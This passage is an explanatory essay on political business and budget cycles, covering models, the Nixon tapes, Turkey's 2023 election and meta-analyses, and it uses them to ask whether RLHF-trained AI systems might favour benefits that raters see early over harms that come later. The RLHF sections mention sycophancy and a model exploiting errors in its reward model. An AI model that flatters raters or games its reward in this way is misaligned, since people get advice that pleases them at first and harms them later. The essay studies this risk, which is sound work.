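# Political business cycles as evidence about AI systems trained on immediate human approval

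## What is a political business cycle, and why compare it with AI training?

A political business cycle is a swing in growth, unemployment or inflation caused by a government's efforts to be re-elected. Typically, voters feel the benefits of a policy before they vote and the harms afterwards. Economists have modelled the pattern since the 1970s and looked for it in many countries. *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus* (Dubois, 2016) drew on some 530 articles and books. Like elections, AI training can select for approval. Many AI companies collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce answers that would rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

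### Turkey before and after the vote of May 2023

Turkey held presidential and parliamentary elections in May 2023. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had been in power for two decades, his party had lost support in the polls, and inflation had passed 85 per cent the previous October. At the end of December 2022, Erdoğan removed the minimum retirement age for people who had started work before September 1999, which allowed about 2.25 million of them to retire immediately (Cyprus Mail, 2022). A week earlier, the government had set the 2023 minimum wage at double its level a year earlier. It also planned energy subsidies of 530 billion lira, up from 200 billion in 2021. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah also reported debt relief and cuts in energy prices. Government guarantees and lending targets for banks set off a credit boom, according to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's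 *Transition Report 2023-24*, and the economy grew by 3.9 per cent year on year in the first half of 2023.

The costs came after Erdoğan won the election. The government raised value-added tax from 18 to 20 per cent and, as The National (2023) reported in July, almost tripled fuel taxes. A new economic team took over, and the central bank raised its main interest rate from 8.5 per cent in June 2023 to 50 per cent in March 2024, according to BreakingNews.ie. Inflation had fallen to about 50 per cent by March 2023 but was 61.5 per cent that September, and by then the lira had lost more than 30 per cent of its value since the start of the year.

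The timing fits the pattern well, but some of the facts have other explanations, and a single election is not enough evidence to separate the causes. Earthquakes in February 2023 did an estimated 100 billion dollars of damage, and the government said that the fuel tax would help to pay for rebuilding. The budget deficit, which the EBRD expected to rise from 1.7 per cent of national income in 2022 to 5.4 per cent in 2023, therefore includes both election and disaster spending. Prices had risen by an average of 72 per cent in 2022, so much of the doubling of the minimum wage only offset inflation. The minimum wage also rose by another 34 per cent in June, after the vote, and the central bank made its last interest rate increase, to 50 per cent, shortly before local elections.

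A government can also delay a policy's harms until after an election without changing its benefits. The tax and spending law that US Republicans passed in July 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to work or do similar activities for 80 hours a month. The requirement accounts for many of the nearly 12 million people whom forecasters expected to lose coverage under the law. Yet nobody would lose coverage for failing the requirement until after the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Axios' *Trump bill's health effects won't be felt until after midterms* (2025). Larry Levitt of KFF, a health policy research organisation, said that Republicans had "backloaded" many of the cuts. States need time to set up a new eligibility check, so the dates alone do not prove an electoral motive.

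### Budgets, economies and parties

A political budget cycle is a swing in government spending, tax rates and the deficit around elections. A political business cycle is a swing around elections in growth, unemployment and inflation, which are harder for a government to steer because they depend on how firms, workers and banks respond. Turkey's pension decision belongs to the budget cycle, and its spurt of growth in early 2023 to the business cycle. A government can easily produce a budget cycle without a business cycle if the extra money is too little or too late to move the whole economy. The evidence for the two therefore differs. In *The Political Business Cycle After 25 Years*, Drazen (2001) judged that explanations built on taxes and spending fit the data much better than those built on monetary policy.

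Economic policies also differ in motive. Opportunistic policy is chosen to win votes, whatever the party's ideology, while partisan policy follows from what a party's supporters want. In his 1977 account of partisan policy, the political scientist Douglas Hibbs argued that conservative governments accept more unemployment to get lower inflation, left-wing governments accept more inflation to get jobs, and the economy swings as power changes hands. Timing helps to distinguish the two motives. Dubois places opportunistic manipulation before an election and partisan manipulation after it. Drazen found a clear partisan effect in the United States, where economic activity was lower in the first part of Republican administrations than in the first part of Democratic ones.

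Strictly, "political business cycle" means the opportunistic kind, though many writers also use it for the partisan kind. Only the opportunistic kind is directly relevant to training by ratings, because a purely partisan government would follow the same policy even if it had no votes left to win.

### Where the idea came from

People suspected that short booms help governments long before there was a theory of political business cycles. The political scientist Edward Tufte opened a 1978 book on the subject with an 1814 remark that steady prosperity does far less to support a government than "those damned spurts which Pitt used to have". Pitt was a former British prime minister.

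The Polish economist Michał Kalecki used the phrase "political business cycle" in 1943. He was concerned mainly with a struggle between social classes over employment and prices, in which the government favoured one side and then the other, and less with elections. Four years later the Swedish economist Johan Åkerman reported that short economic cycles in the United States between 1830 and 1945 had followed the four-year rhythm of presidential elections, but he did not explain precisely why.

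In 1957, Anthony Downs assumed that politicians want office for the income, prestige and power that come with it. Most economic models of the time instead treated the government as a planner trying to make the public as well off as possible. Downs described the government as "an entrepreneur selling policies for votes instead of products for money", but he did not work out what such a government would do to unemployment or inflation.

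At a 1971 symposium on the Employment Act of 1946, Milton Friedman said that he would predict "with great confidence a four-year cycle", with unemployment lowest in presidential election years and inflation highest in the year after. He would predict this only if the authorities knew very precisely how monetary and fiscal policy work in the short run and were not bound by a rigid, well-enforced rule. Neither condition can be taken for granted. For example, a government that misjudges the delay between a stimulus and its effect may get its boom after the election.

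In April 1975, William Nordhaus published the model that shaped the field. In it, a government facing voters with short memories stimulates the economy before an election and slows it down afterwards. Dubois gives several reasons why this paper caught on when earlier ones had not. Nordhaus had worked alongside Gerald Kramer and Ray Fair, who had both found that economic conditions affect how Americans vote, so there was now evidence for the motive that Downs had assumed. The paper also combined a formal model with a test on data. Economists wanted to explain unstable inflation, and after Watergate readers were receptive to a cynical view of politicians. Drazen adds that many economists saw Richard Nixon's conduct before the 1972 election as a real example of the behavior Nordhaus described.

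In the same month, Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace published a paper that persuaded many economists to assume that people foresee what governments will do. This assumption undercut Nordhaus's theory, because voters who foresee the slump have no reason to reward the boom. Some of the first statistical tests supported Nordhaus and others contradicted him. Starting in 1988, Kenneth Rogoff and Anne Sibert revived the idea in a different form. In their models, voters are rational but learn only with a delay how competent a government is, and the government uses its budget to signal its competence. Their work shifted attention from the business cycle towards the budget cycle.

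### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large sample of writing, mostly from the web. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then ran on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and other later training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Developers partly teach a model to answer this way by training it on example questions and answers. RLHF follows, in four steps.

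The model first writes two or more answers to the same prompt.

Raters then compare the answers. A rater is anyone whose judgment of a model's answer goes into training. Raters commonly use a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers often keep only which answer won. The winner only has to be rated better than the other answer, and sometimes both are wrong.

In the third step developers build a reward model, because training calls for far more judgments than people could supply. A reward model is usually a second language model, altered so that it outputs a single number, the score, for any prompt and answer. Developers fit it to the raters' choices with a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

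P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the rater has a 50 per cent chance of picking A. If A leads by one point, the chance is about 73 per cent, and if it leads by two, about 88 per cent. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Since only the gap between two scores matters, a score has no meaning on its own.

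Finally, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(model, starting model)

where x is the prompt and y the answer. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for each answer have moved from those of the version that entered this stage of training. The number β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it chase the score. Optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes a model toward high-scoring answers and away from its starting behaviour, therefore rises as β falls. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what raters want, and a model that pursues an approximation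 too hard can exploit its errors.

In most reinforcement learning, an agent acts many times in a row, and a discount factor sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. But in standard RLHF, as Lambert explains, an episode is one prompt and one answer. The answer is scored as a whole and nothing comes after it, although developers can treat a conversation of several turns as a longer episode.

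RLHF is also only one of the methods developers use to finish training a model. Another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scores answers by whether they pass a check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. According to Lambert, most of the innovation now happens there. Human ratings still do much to shape a model's tone, style and other behaviour that a program can't mark right or wrong.

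### Who rates, and when

Paid workers supply much of the data. Specialist firms organise these workers, and the developer and the firm agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt.

Ordinary users rate answers too, often without thinking of it as rating. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The company added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) builds a reward from the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. It gives three reasons for using hearts: they are plentiful in total,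 easy to interpret, and correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users keep coming back.

Developers can use both paid and unpaid ratings to train the same system. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 generations of models. Trained annotators read a conversation, or held one themselves, and ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. Those rankings provided the main reward. The team also built models to predict whether users would give a heart or a thumb, write a comment, or carry on the conversation within ten minutes. User behaviour was noisy even after heavy filtering, and the team used only the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up to help select training examples.

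AI models are the third source of ratings, and by far the cheapest, at less than a cent per judgment. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early large-scale example, a language model uses written principles to choose the better of two answers. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, human ratings contain more random error and AI ratings more systematic error. The leading companies have not made public how they now mix the two.

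Raters usually judge an answer soon after it is given. A paid worker decides on reading it, and a user presses a button in the chat window or, in Meta's case, types another message within minutes. Immediate approval means a rating of this kind, given before the consequences of an answer are known. The delay hardly matters for some answers, since a rater can tell at once whether a joke is funny or a sum is correct. But someone who asks for advice about a medicine, a contract or a quarrel with a relative will learn only later whether it was any good. Developers could wait for later signals, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* mentions one, whether a user returns the next day. However, a return visit doesn't show that the advice worked.

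### The question

Elections and RLHF both select for approval that people give before they have seen all the consequences. A Turkish voter in May 2023 had the pension but had not yet paid the fuel tax. Similarly, a rater has read the advice but has not yet experienced the results of following it. The following sections examine whether this similarity is enough to push both governments and models towards benefits that appear early and harms that appear late, or whether the differences between them outweigh it.

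## Why would a government seeking re-election produce a cycle?

In Nordhaus's 1975 model, a government wins the most votes by slowing the economy after one election and creating a boom before the next. Dubois gives a two-period version short enough to work through by hand.

### Nordhaus's model in two periods

The economy has a normal level of output, Ȳ, which it produces whenever inflation matches what people expected. Surprise inflation raises output above normal:

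Y = Ȳ + g(π − πᵉ)

Here Y is output, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and g is the extra output from one point of surprise inflation. A common explanation for this extra output is that workers and firms agree wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper for firms in real terms, so they hire more people. Economists call this relation between inflation and output a Phillips curve and often write it in terms of unemployment, which falls as output rises.

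People in the model expect inflation to match the previous period's, so any change surprises them. The government can therefore push output above normal only by letting inflation rise, and it has to accept output below normal to bring inflation down.

Voters dislike inflation, and they would like output to exceed its normal level by an amount a. Their verdict on a single period is

V = −l(Ȳ + a − Y)² − mπ

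where l measures how much they mind a shortfall in output and m how much they mind inflation. The election comes at the end of the second period, when voters have partly forgotten the first. The government maximises

V₁ / (1 + ρ) + V₂

where ρ is the rate of forgetting. If ρ is 0.5, the first period counts two-thirds as much as the second. If ρ is zero, voters remember both equally well.

Just before the vote, a little more inflation brings output closer to what voters want, and each point of it costs m. The government raises inflation until the gain from one more small step equals the cost, which happens when 2lg(a − g × change in inflation) = m. Rearranged, this gives

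change in inflation before the election = a/g − m/(2lg²)

Inflation just after an election costs the government more, because people come to expect it and it carries over into the next period. Voters then hold it against the government twice: once for the period in which it appeared, which they have partly forgotten, and once at full strength for the election period. The right-hand side of the balance becomes m + (1 + ρ)m instead of m, and so

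change in inflation after the election = a/g − m(2 + ρ)/(2lg²)

For example, let l and g both equal 1, m equal 2 and a equal 1.5, and let inflation start at 5 per cent.

| | Some forgetting (ρ = 0.5) | Perfect memory (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in inflation after the election | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Inflation after the election | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Change in inflation before the next election | +0.5 | +0.5 |
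| Inflation before the next election | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Because g is 1, output moves by the same amounts. With some forgetting, output is one point below normal after the election and half a point above normal before the next one.

Voters' forgetting makes the slump deeper but leaves the boom unchanged. The government can cut output more sharply early in its term because voters will have half forgotten the loss by election day but will still enjoy the lower inflation.

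The cycle would occur even if voters remembered everything. Inflation would still fall by half a point and then rise by half a point, because voters judge the government only on what happens before the vote. If the government had held inflation at 4.5 per cent through the election period, voters would have scored that period at −11.25. The boom raises the score to −11, a gain of a quarter of a point. But it also leaves inflation half a point higher, which lowers the score by a full point in every later period until some government brings inflation down again. The government does not take these later losses into account.

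Nordhaus (1989), in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle*, solved a similar model without forgetting and also found a cycle. Unemployment was high and inflation fell in the first half of each term, and the reverse happened in the second half. In his model, voters' dislike of inflation grew more than proportionally as inflation rose, so inflation settled into a swing around a long-run average. Dubois's simpler version lacks this feature. In the example with forgetting, inflation ends each term half a point lower than it began, and it would keep falling without limit over many terms.

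A slump after the election also requires parameters within a certain range. If voters minded inflation half as much (m = 1, with ρ = 0.5), inflation would rise by a quarter of a point after the election and by a full point before the next one. Output would stay above normal throughout, though it would still be highest at the election.

### How much does forgetting matter?

Nordhaus originally assumed that voters' memories fade by a constant 3 per cent a year. Later researchers estimated rates between 50 and 144 per cent. *Hyperbolic Memory Discounting and the Political Business Cycle* (Findley, 2015) tested low, moderate and high rates in a continuous-time version of the model. Over each four-year term, unemployment swung between 4 and 11 per cent at the low rate, 4 and 30 per cent at the moderate rate, and 4 and 95 per cent at the high rate. The lowest figure was the same each time, so here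 too the rate of forgetting changed only the depth of the slump.

No democracy has unemployment of 95 per cent, so something in that version is wrong. Findley suspects the assumption that voters forget at a constant rate. Psychologists have found since the 1890s that people lose recent memories faster than old ones. When Findley used the form of forgetting that best fits laboratory data, the swing in unemployment shrank to between 2.7 and 2.9 points, whichever overall level of forgetting he chose. A government gains less from an early slump if voters still remember much of it years later.

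American unemployment moved by an average of 3.4 points in the recessions after 1948, so the revised figure is at least plausible. The match is weak evidence for the theory, since recessions have many causes and Findley compared only their size. If one removes forgetting from his equations, unemployment still starts high after an election and falls steadily until the next.

### What the model leaves out

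In Dubois's version, the government sets inflation directly, which real governments cannot do. Tufte argued in his 1978 book that a government seeking votes needs policies it can start quickly and that bring "clear and immediate economic benefits to a large number of voters". Taxes and cash transfers fit that description much better than unemployment does.

The model also assumes a fixed election date. In Japan and the United Kingdom, the government can usually choose when to hold an election within a legal limit. A prime minister can wait for a boom that would have come anyway and call the election then. Elections would still coincide with good times, though no one had manipulated the economy. A researcher who looked only at growth around elections could not distinguish this timing from manipulation.

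The model also has no opposition party and no distinction between a safe government and one in danger of losing, even though a government that is certain to win has no reason to produce a cycle.

The government in the model wants only votes. Real parties also have programmes they believe in, but this difference matters less than it seems, because a party has to win to carry out its programme. Nordhaus showed in 1989 that if voters give more weight to recent events, even a purely ideological party will move some consumption from just after one election to just before the next. The party doesn't care which year the consumption falls in, so it can improve its chance of staying in office without giving up anything it wants.

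### The objection from rational expectations

Nordhaus's cycle depends on voters rewarding the boom at every election without ever learning that a recession follows it. In *Macroeconomics and Politics*, Alesina (1988) listed this among the model's main assumptions.

Suppose instead that people foresee inflation correctly. Then π − πᵉ is always zero, and output stays at its normal level whatever the government does. Inflation loses votes without raising output, so in Dubois's version the government sets it at zero in both periods. Alesina describes a worse outcome, in which the government cannot commit itself to low inflation. People know that it will be tempted to surprise them, so they expect higher inflation, and they get it, with no gain in output. The government does not produce a boom before elections in either case.

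Rogoff and Sibert (1988), in *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles*, pointed out that the objection applies to more than inflation. Suppose a government cuts taxes before an election and has to raise more revenue afterwards. Voters who understand this know they will pay for the cut themselves. They have no obvious reason to prefer a government that spreads taxes badly over time, or to think it will govern well in its next term.

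Nordhaus replied that the objection assumes "ultrarational" voters, who have the same information as the parties, look only to the future and never forget. But he accepted that voters can learn, and thought any regular political cycle would probably fade as they did. Experiments and election data are needed to show how real voters behave, but a cycle can arise even among rational voters if they know less than the government does.

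### Signalling competence

In Rogoff and Sibert's model, rational voters understand exactly what governments are tempted to do, but a government knows before voters do how efficiently it is running, say, national defence.

Every government in the model has to provide the same public services. A more competent one needs less money to do so, and competence lasts for a while, so voters have good reason to care about it. Before an election, events happen in this order:

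1. The incumbent learns how competent it currently is.
2. It sets taxes, and voters see their tax bills.
3. Voters see any late news unrelated to the economy, such as a debate or a foreign crisis, and then vote.
4. If taxes were too low to pay for the services, the government covers the gap by creating money, which does more economic harm than the tax would have done.
5. Voters find out how much money the government created and how competent it was.

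Suppose the least competent government would need 100 to provide the services and the incumbent needs only 90. An honest tax bill would be 90. If voters took bills at face value, the incumbent could charge 85, appear to need only 85, and create the missing 5 after the vote. But voters know the incumbent is tempted to do this, so they correctly infer from a bill of 85 that the government needs 90 and is hiding 5.

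If the incumbent charged the 90 it needs, voters would still take it for a government that needs perhaps 93 and is hiding the other 3. It therefore cuts taxes too far, just to get credit for the competence it has.

Governments do not all distort policy by the same amount. Let c be a government's competence and D the shortfall it hides until after the vote. The incumbent puts weight x on winning and 1 − x on the public's welfare. U is its chance of winning, which rises with the competence voters see in it, and W is the harm done by D. A government that wants to pass for one slightly more competent has to cut taxes by the difference in competence, plus whatever extra amount the better government is hiding. In equilibrium the votes gained are worth exactly as much as the extra harm, so no government gains by pretending. That condition gives

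D′(c) = xU′(c) / [(1 − x)W′(D)] − 1

where the marks stand for the effect of a small increase. The hidden shortfall grows with competence when the fraction is greater than one and shrinks when it is less than one.

Governments of middling competence distort policy the most. The least competent government hides nothing, because voters will recognise it whatever it does and hiding would cause harm without winning votes. Rogoff and Sibert note an exception when there is a ceiling on taxes, since that government may then have to create money to pay its bills. Somewhat more competent governments have to cut taxes far enough that worse ones would not find it worth copying them. The distortion eventually shrinks again because very competent governments are already likely to win, and appearing a little more competent adds less to their chances.

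In this model, a popular government manipulates less only if it is also fairly competent. For a weak incumbent, a rise in popularity can make manipulation more worthwhile by bringing victory within reach.

Voters in the model work out the incumbent's competence exactly from the tax bill, so they are not fooled. If the incumbent has only a forecast of its own competence, voters work out that forecast, and the remaining errors do not systematically favour the incumbent. The distortion harms the public, but elections also give it more competent governments on average than it would have without them. There is no distortion between elections, because voters will know the incumbent's true competence before they next vote.

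The result depends on strong assumptions. Voters need to know how every type of government would behave, which is a lot to expect of them. Rogoff and Sibert also restrict what voters may believe, to rule out outcomes where governments of different competence all set the same tax. And the incumbent has to care at least a little about the public's welfare. If it cared only about winning, it would accept any amount of damage for a slightly better chance of re-election, and low taxes would no longer distinguish competent governments from incompetent ones.

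Rogoff and Sibert also considered whether voters could stop the distortion by punishing governments that had cheated in the past. In principle this could work if parties cared enough about the distant future. But they doubted that it would do much, because the punishment would come only at the next election, years later, and millions of voters would have to agree on when to impose it.

### From taxes to visible spending

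*Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (Rogoff, 1990) applied the same idea to a choice between kinds of spending. Rogoff and Sibert describe an earlier version in which voters see taxes and day-to-day government spending before they vote but learn about public investment only later. An incumbent can then look competent by spending more on services and less on investments such as bridge maintenance, whose neglect may not show by election day.

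Alesina pointed out that, under theories of this kind, the manipulation should involve highly visible items, such as cash transfers, new services and lower charges for public services. It should also come just before the vote, since voters who had time to work out the cost would no longer be impressed. It need not affect employment, so the absence of an election cycle in unemployment would be evidence against Nordhaus's model but not against Rogoff's.

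Voters may also be unsure what a government wants. In *Pork Barrel Cycles* (2006), Drazen and Eslava modelled an incumbent who directs spending at particular groups before an election. A voter whose town gets a new road cannot tell whether the government is buying votes or really favours that kind of spending. Because the government might really favour it, and so keep building roads after the election, the voter can rationally support the government while suspecting its motives. In the model, towns with more undecided voters get more of the spending, at the expense of things those voters care less about.

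### Governments that do not know their own competence

Rogoff and Sibert assume that a government knows how competent it is. Nordhaus remarked that a sceptic might say politicians "are often the last people to discover their own incompetence". Hanusch and Keefer explain that later models of budget cycles dropped this assumption and kept only the government's ability to take actions that voters can't see.

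The best-known of these later models is in *Political budget cycles* (Shi and Svensson, 2006). The incumbent decides how much to borrow before it knows how well it will perform. Borrowing pays for more public services before the election but must be repaid afterwards. Some voters follow the public accounts and see the borrowing, while others see only the services and have to guess how much is due to competence and how much to debt.

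Suppose an average government could provide services worth 100 without borrowing, and uninformed voters expect it to borrow 3 more. If they see services worth 103, they subtract the 3 and conclude that the government is average. If the government had borrowed nothing, they would have seen 100, subtracted the same 3 and judged it below average. So it borrows only to avoid looking worse than it is. As in Rogoff and Sibert's model, this distortion occurs even though voters are right on average.

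Voters get something in return for the cycle in Rogoff and Sibert's model, because they can judge the government's competence by the size of the tax cut. In Shi and Svensson's model, a government that does not know its own competence can't adjust its borrowing to it, so voters can't learn about competence from the borrowing. They would learn just as much from the services if nobody borrowed and everybody knew it. Limiting pre-election borrowing would therefore do less harm in Shi and Svensson's model than limiting tax cuts would do in Rogoff and Sibert's.

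*Conditional Political Budget Cycles*, an earlier version of Svensson and Shi's paper, says that the size of the cycle depends on how much politicians gain by staying in office and on the share of voters who are informed. Extra borrowing does not impress voters who can see it, so a government has less reason to borrow when more voters are informed. The cycle disappears only if every voter is informed.

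In *Uninformed voters with (im)precise expectations* (2024), the cycle also depends on how unsure uninformed voters are about the government's competence. If these voters already have a firm opinion, a few more services will not change it much. Shi and Svensson assume that the government repays all its extra debt after the election. When Wang, Bohn and Veiga (2023) allowed it to repay only part, they found that a more opportunistic politician may sometimes do better with a smaller deficit, so a stronger desire for office does not always produce a bigger cycle.

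### Benefits before the vote, costs after it

These models differ widely in their assumptions about voters. Nordhaus's voters expect the past to repeat itself, while Rogoff and Sibert's can infer a government's competence from the taxes it sets. But in all the models, voters see at least some of a policy's benefits before they judge the government, and at least some voters see its full costs only afterwards.

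The cycle disappears if the costs become visible before the election. In Rogoff and Sibert's model, the incumbent has no reason to cut taxes too far if voters already know how competent it is. In Shi and Svensson's, it has no reason to borrow if everyone can see the debt. In Nordhaus's, the cycle would disappear if voters took into account the inflation still to come. Perfect memory would not help them, because that inflation comes after the vote.

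The comparison with AI training therefore does not depend on raters being foolish or forgetful.

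## Do governments really spend and tax by the election calendar?

US president Richard Nixon's first term (1969–1973) is the best-known case of a political business cycle. Monetary and fiscal policy were tight in the first two years. Nixon imposed wage and price controls in mid-1971, and the government then expanded its budget rapidly. Growth was high in 1972, and Nixon won re-election that November. *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States* (Heckelman 2001) called this term the strongest evidence for the theory.

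### Nixon and the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets interest rates, not the president. Its chairman from 1970 was Arthur Burns, a former adviser to Nixon. Hidden microphones recorded Nixon's White House conversations from February 1971, and the economist Burton Abrams published extracts in *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (2006). They show Nixon pressing Burns for easier money before the election. In December 1971, Burns told Nixon by telephone that the discount rate, at which the Federal Reserve lends to banks, had been cut, and that he wanted its policy committee to go further. Nixon told him to "kick 'em up the rump a little".

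The Nixon tapes are direct evidence of motive, which economic data cannot provide, but they are weaker evidence that Nixon's pressure on Burns changed policy. Burns had other reasons to cut rates, since unemployment was close to 6 per cent in late 1971 and price controls were holding inflation down.

Scholars also disagree about how much of the cycle was electoral. In a 1984 case study of the period, Keller and May counted only the expansion as manipulation and considered the earlier squeeze ordinary Republican policy. Heckelman thinks Nixon probably planned both the squeeze and the expansion with the election in mind, because he abandoned his party's ideology so readily during the expansion.

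Even if Heckelman is right, this was one term of one president. The theory is that elections regularly produce such swings, so testing it requires data on many elections.

### From economies to budgets

Tests on more than a century of American data have mostly found little evidence that governments time the economy to elections. Heckelman and Robert Whaples found that between 1869 and 1929, neither output nor prices differed much from expected levels in presidential election years or the years after. Michael Klein found that 26 of the 34 presidential elections from 1854 to 1990 took place during an economic expansion, and that expansions typically ended soon after the vote. If governments were producing booms on purpose, recessions should also have been more likely than usual to end shortly before a vote, but they were not. The count of 26 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the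 American economy spends more time growing than shrinking.

Davidson, Fratianni and von Hagen used data from 1905 to 1984 and found that unemployment, inflation, the deficit and money growth changed course before elections only when they had recently been moving against the incumbent. They found no effect on growth in output per head. The result gives the theory some support, because a government in trouble has the most to gain from a boom, but such a government also has reasons unrelated to the election to change course.

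Results like these cannot distinguish a government that never tried to create a boom from one that tried and failed. Budget data can show whether governments try. Heckelman says this is why research turned from business cycles to policy cycles, for which he thought there was strong modern evidence even where the economy itself showed no cycle.

In one early study of 85 countries between 1975 and 1995, Shi and Svensson found that government deficits were almost 1 per cent of GDP larger in election years. Other researchers found no cycle, or found one only in some countries or kinds of spending.

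### Two meta-analyses

*Seeing the forest through the trees* (Philips 2016) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and treats each estimate as one observation. Philips searched for English-language journal articles published from 2000 to 2015 and kept 88 studies with 1,198 estimates. Of these estimates, 699 concerned spending, 243 revenue, 234 the budget balance and only 22 debt.

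The studies used different units, so Philips converted each estimate into a partial correlation:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The degrees of freedom, df, are roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the study estimated. A partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the budget follows the election calendar after allowing for the study's other variables, such as growth.

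The average partial correlation with elections was 0.05 for spending, −0.05 for revenue and −0.11 for the budget balance, which means larger deficits around elections. By a common convention, correlations below 0.10 in absolute value are small. Squaring the correlations shows that elections account for about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in spending that other variables leave unexplained, and about 1.2 per cent of that variation in the balance. The effects are still statistically distinguishable from zero because there are so many estimates.

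Philips found no sign that governments consistently favour the most visible items, as Rogoff's theory suggests. There was no clear effect on current spending (such as salaries and subsidies), capital spending (such as roads), education or health. The clearest effect was on grants from one level of government to another, and total spending rose more reliably than most of its parts. Philips suggests that governments may raise many items at once.

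Some studies probably overstated the effect. Most of each year's budget carries over from the year before, and studies that did not account for this found larger cycles than studies that did.

A more serious problem is selective reporting. Researchers may leave out results that show no effect, and journals may reject them. The results that reach print then overstate the truth, and small studies overstate it most, because an imprecise estimate has to be large to count as statistically significant. This gives researchers a way to detect the problem. They fit the line

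r = β₀ + β₁ × SE

where SE is the standard error of each partial correlation. If reporting is honest, imprecise studies should scatter more widely around the same average, and β₁ should be near zero. A positive β₁ means that imprecise studies report systematically larger effects. The intercept β₀ estimates what a perfectly precise study would find.

In a 2016 draft, Cazals and Mandon fitted this line to 1,331 estimates from 57 studies, counting falls in revenue and in the budget balance as positive effects. They put β₁ between about 0.64 and 0.92 and β₀ between 0.021 and 0.033. If β₁ is 0.8 and β₀ is 0.025, a study with a standard error of 0.05 would report, on average, an effect of 0.065, with 0.04 of it due to selection. The ratios of estimates to their standard errors also bunched around two, the usual threshold for publishing a result as significant. Cazals and Mandon concluded that leaders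 do manipulate budgets, but much less than the literature suggests.

Mandon and Cazals reached a harsher conclusion in the published version of their paper, *Political Budget Cycles* (2019). Across 1,037 regressions from 46 studies, they found "little, if any, systematic evidence" that national leaders manipulate budgets to be re-elected. They found much clearer evidence that researchers report results selectively, though less than they did 25 years earlier.

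Philips also detected publication bias, but the effects on spending, revenue, the budget balance and debt all remained after correcting for it. The two analyses drew on different studies, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Almost half of Philips's estimates came from single countries, and more than a third concerned municipal, state or provincial elections, where Philips generally found larger effects on spending. The 2016 draft covered only studies that compared national budgets in at least two countries. It also included working papers that journal editors had not yet screened.

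The analyses also differ in how they use the correction. Philips reports uncorrected averages of 0.05 and −0.11, then uses the correction to check whether some effect remains. The main estimate in the 2016 draft is already corrected.

When the true average is close to zero, modest changes like these can decide whether it counts as an effect. Even the draft found strong evidence of a cycle only in the balance between spending and revenue, not in either one separately. That could happen if some governments spend more before elections while others tax less. Philips's largest average was also for the balance, so the case for a cycle is strongest there.

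### Recent evidence from Europe and emerging economies

*Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27* (Afonso, Alves and Leal, 2026) uses quarterly data on all 27 EU member states from 2000 to 2024. For each budget item, it measures the change from the same quarter a year earlier, as a share of GDP. It tests whether that change was larger in the quarter of an election and the three quarters before it.

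The study compares each country with its own average and removes the effect of anything that affected all 27 countries in a given quarter, such as a Europe-wide recession. It also accounts for each country's growth, unemployment, debt and earlier budgets.

Primary spending, which excludes interest on debt, rose by 0.49 per cent of GDP more than it otherwise would have, with a standard error of 0.15. Transfers and other items accounted for 0.29 points of this, public investment for 0.09, public employees' pay for 0.08, and government purchases of goods and services for 0.03. The effects on investment and purchases were only weakly significant. Revenue did not change significantly.

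Investment and transfers began to rise as much as 18 months before the vote, as expected of projects that take time to plan. Pay was the only item that rose significantly in the election quarter alone. The overall effect was much smaller in countries with debts above 90 per cent of GDP and somewhat smaller under coalition governments, but the evidence for both differences was weak.

The pattern is similar in poorer countries. de Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu (2023), in *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies*, studied 104 countries from 1993 to 2022. They had only annual data, so they split each election between two years according to its month. A May election, for example, counts as 5/12 in its own year and 7/12 in the year before, because seven of the preceding twelve months fall in that earlier year.

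The primary deficit grew by 0.6 per cent of GDP around elections and primary spending by 0.5 per cent. Revenue from indirect taxes, such as sales taxes and customs duties, fell by 0.3 per cent. The increase in the deficit was as large as the average primary deficit in these countries.

In the year after the vote, governments reversed most of the extra spending, about half of it by cutting public investment. They did not significantly reduce the deficit. The debt can therefore build up over several elections, whereas Shi and Svensson assume that governments repay it in full.

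De Haan and colleagues found no significant difference between democracies and other regimes. A theory about winning votes does not easily explain this, since many autocrats are in no danger of losing. They may still want a large victory, to show their strength and discourage opponents. If so, a government can have reason to buy approval even when it does not need that approval to stay in office.

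### Taxes after the vote

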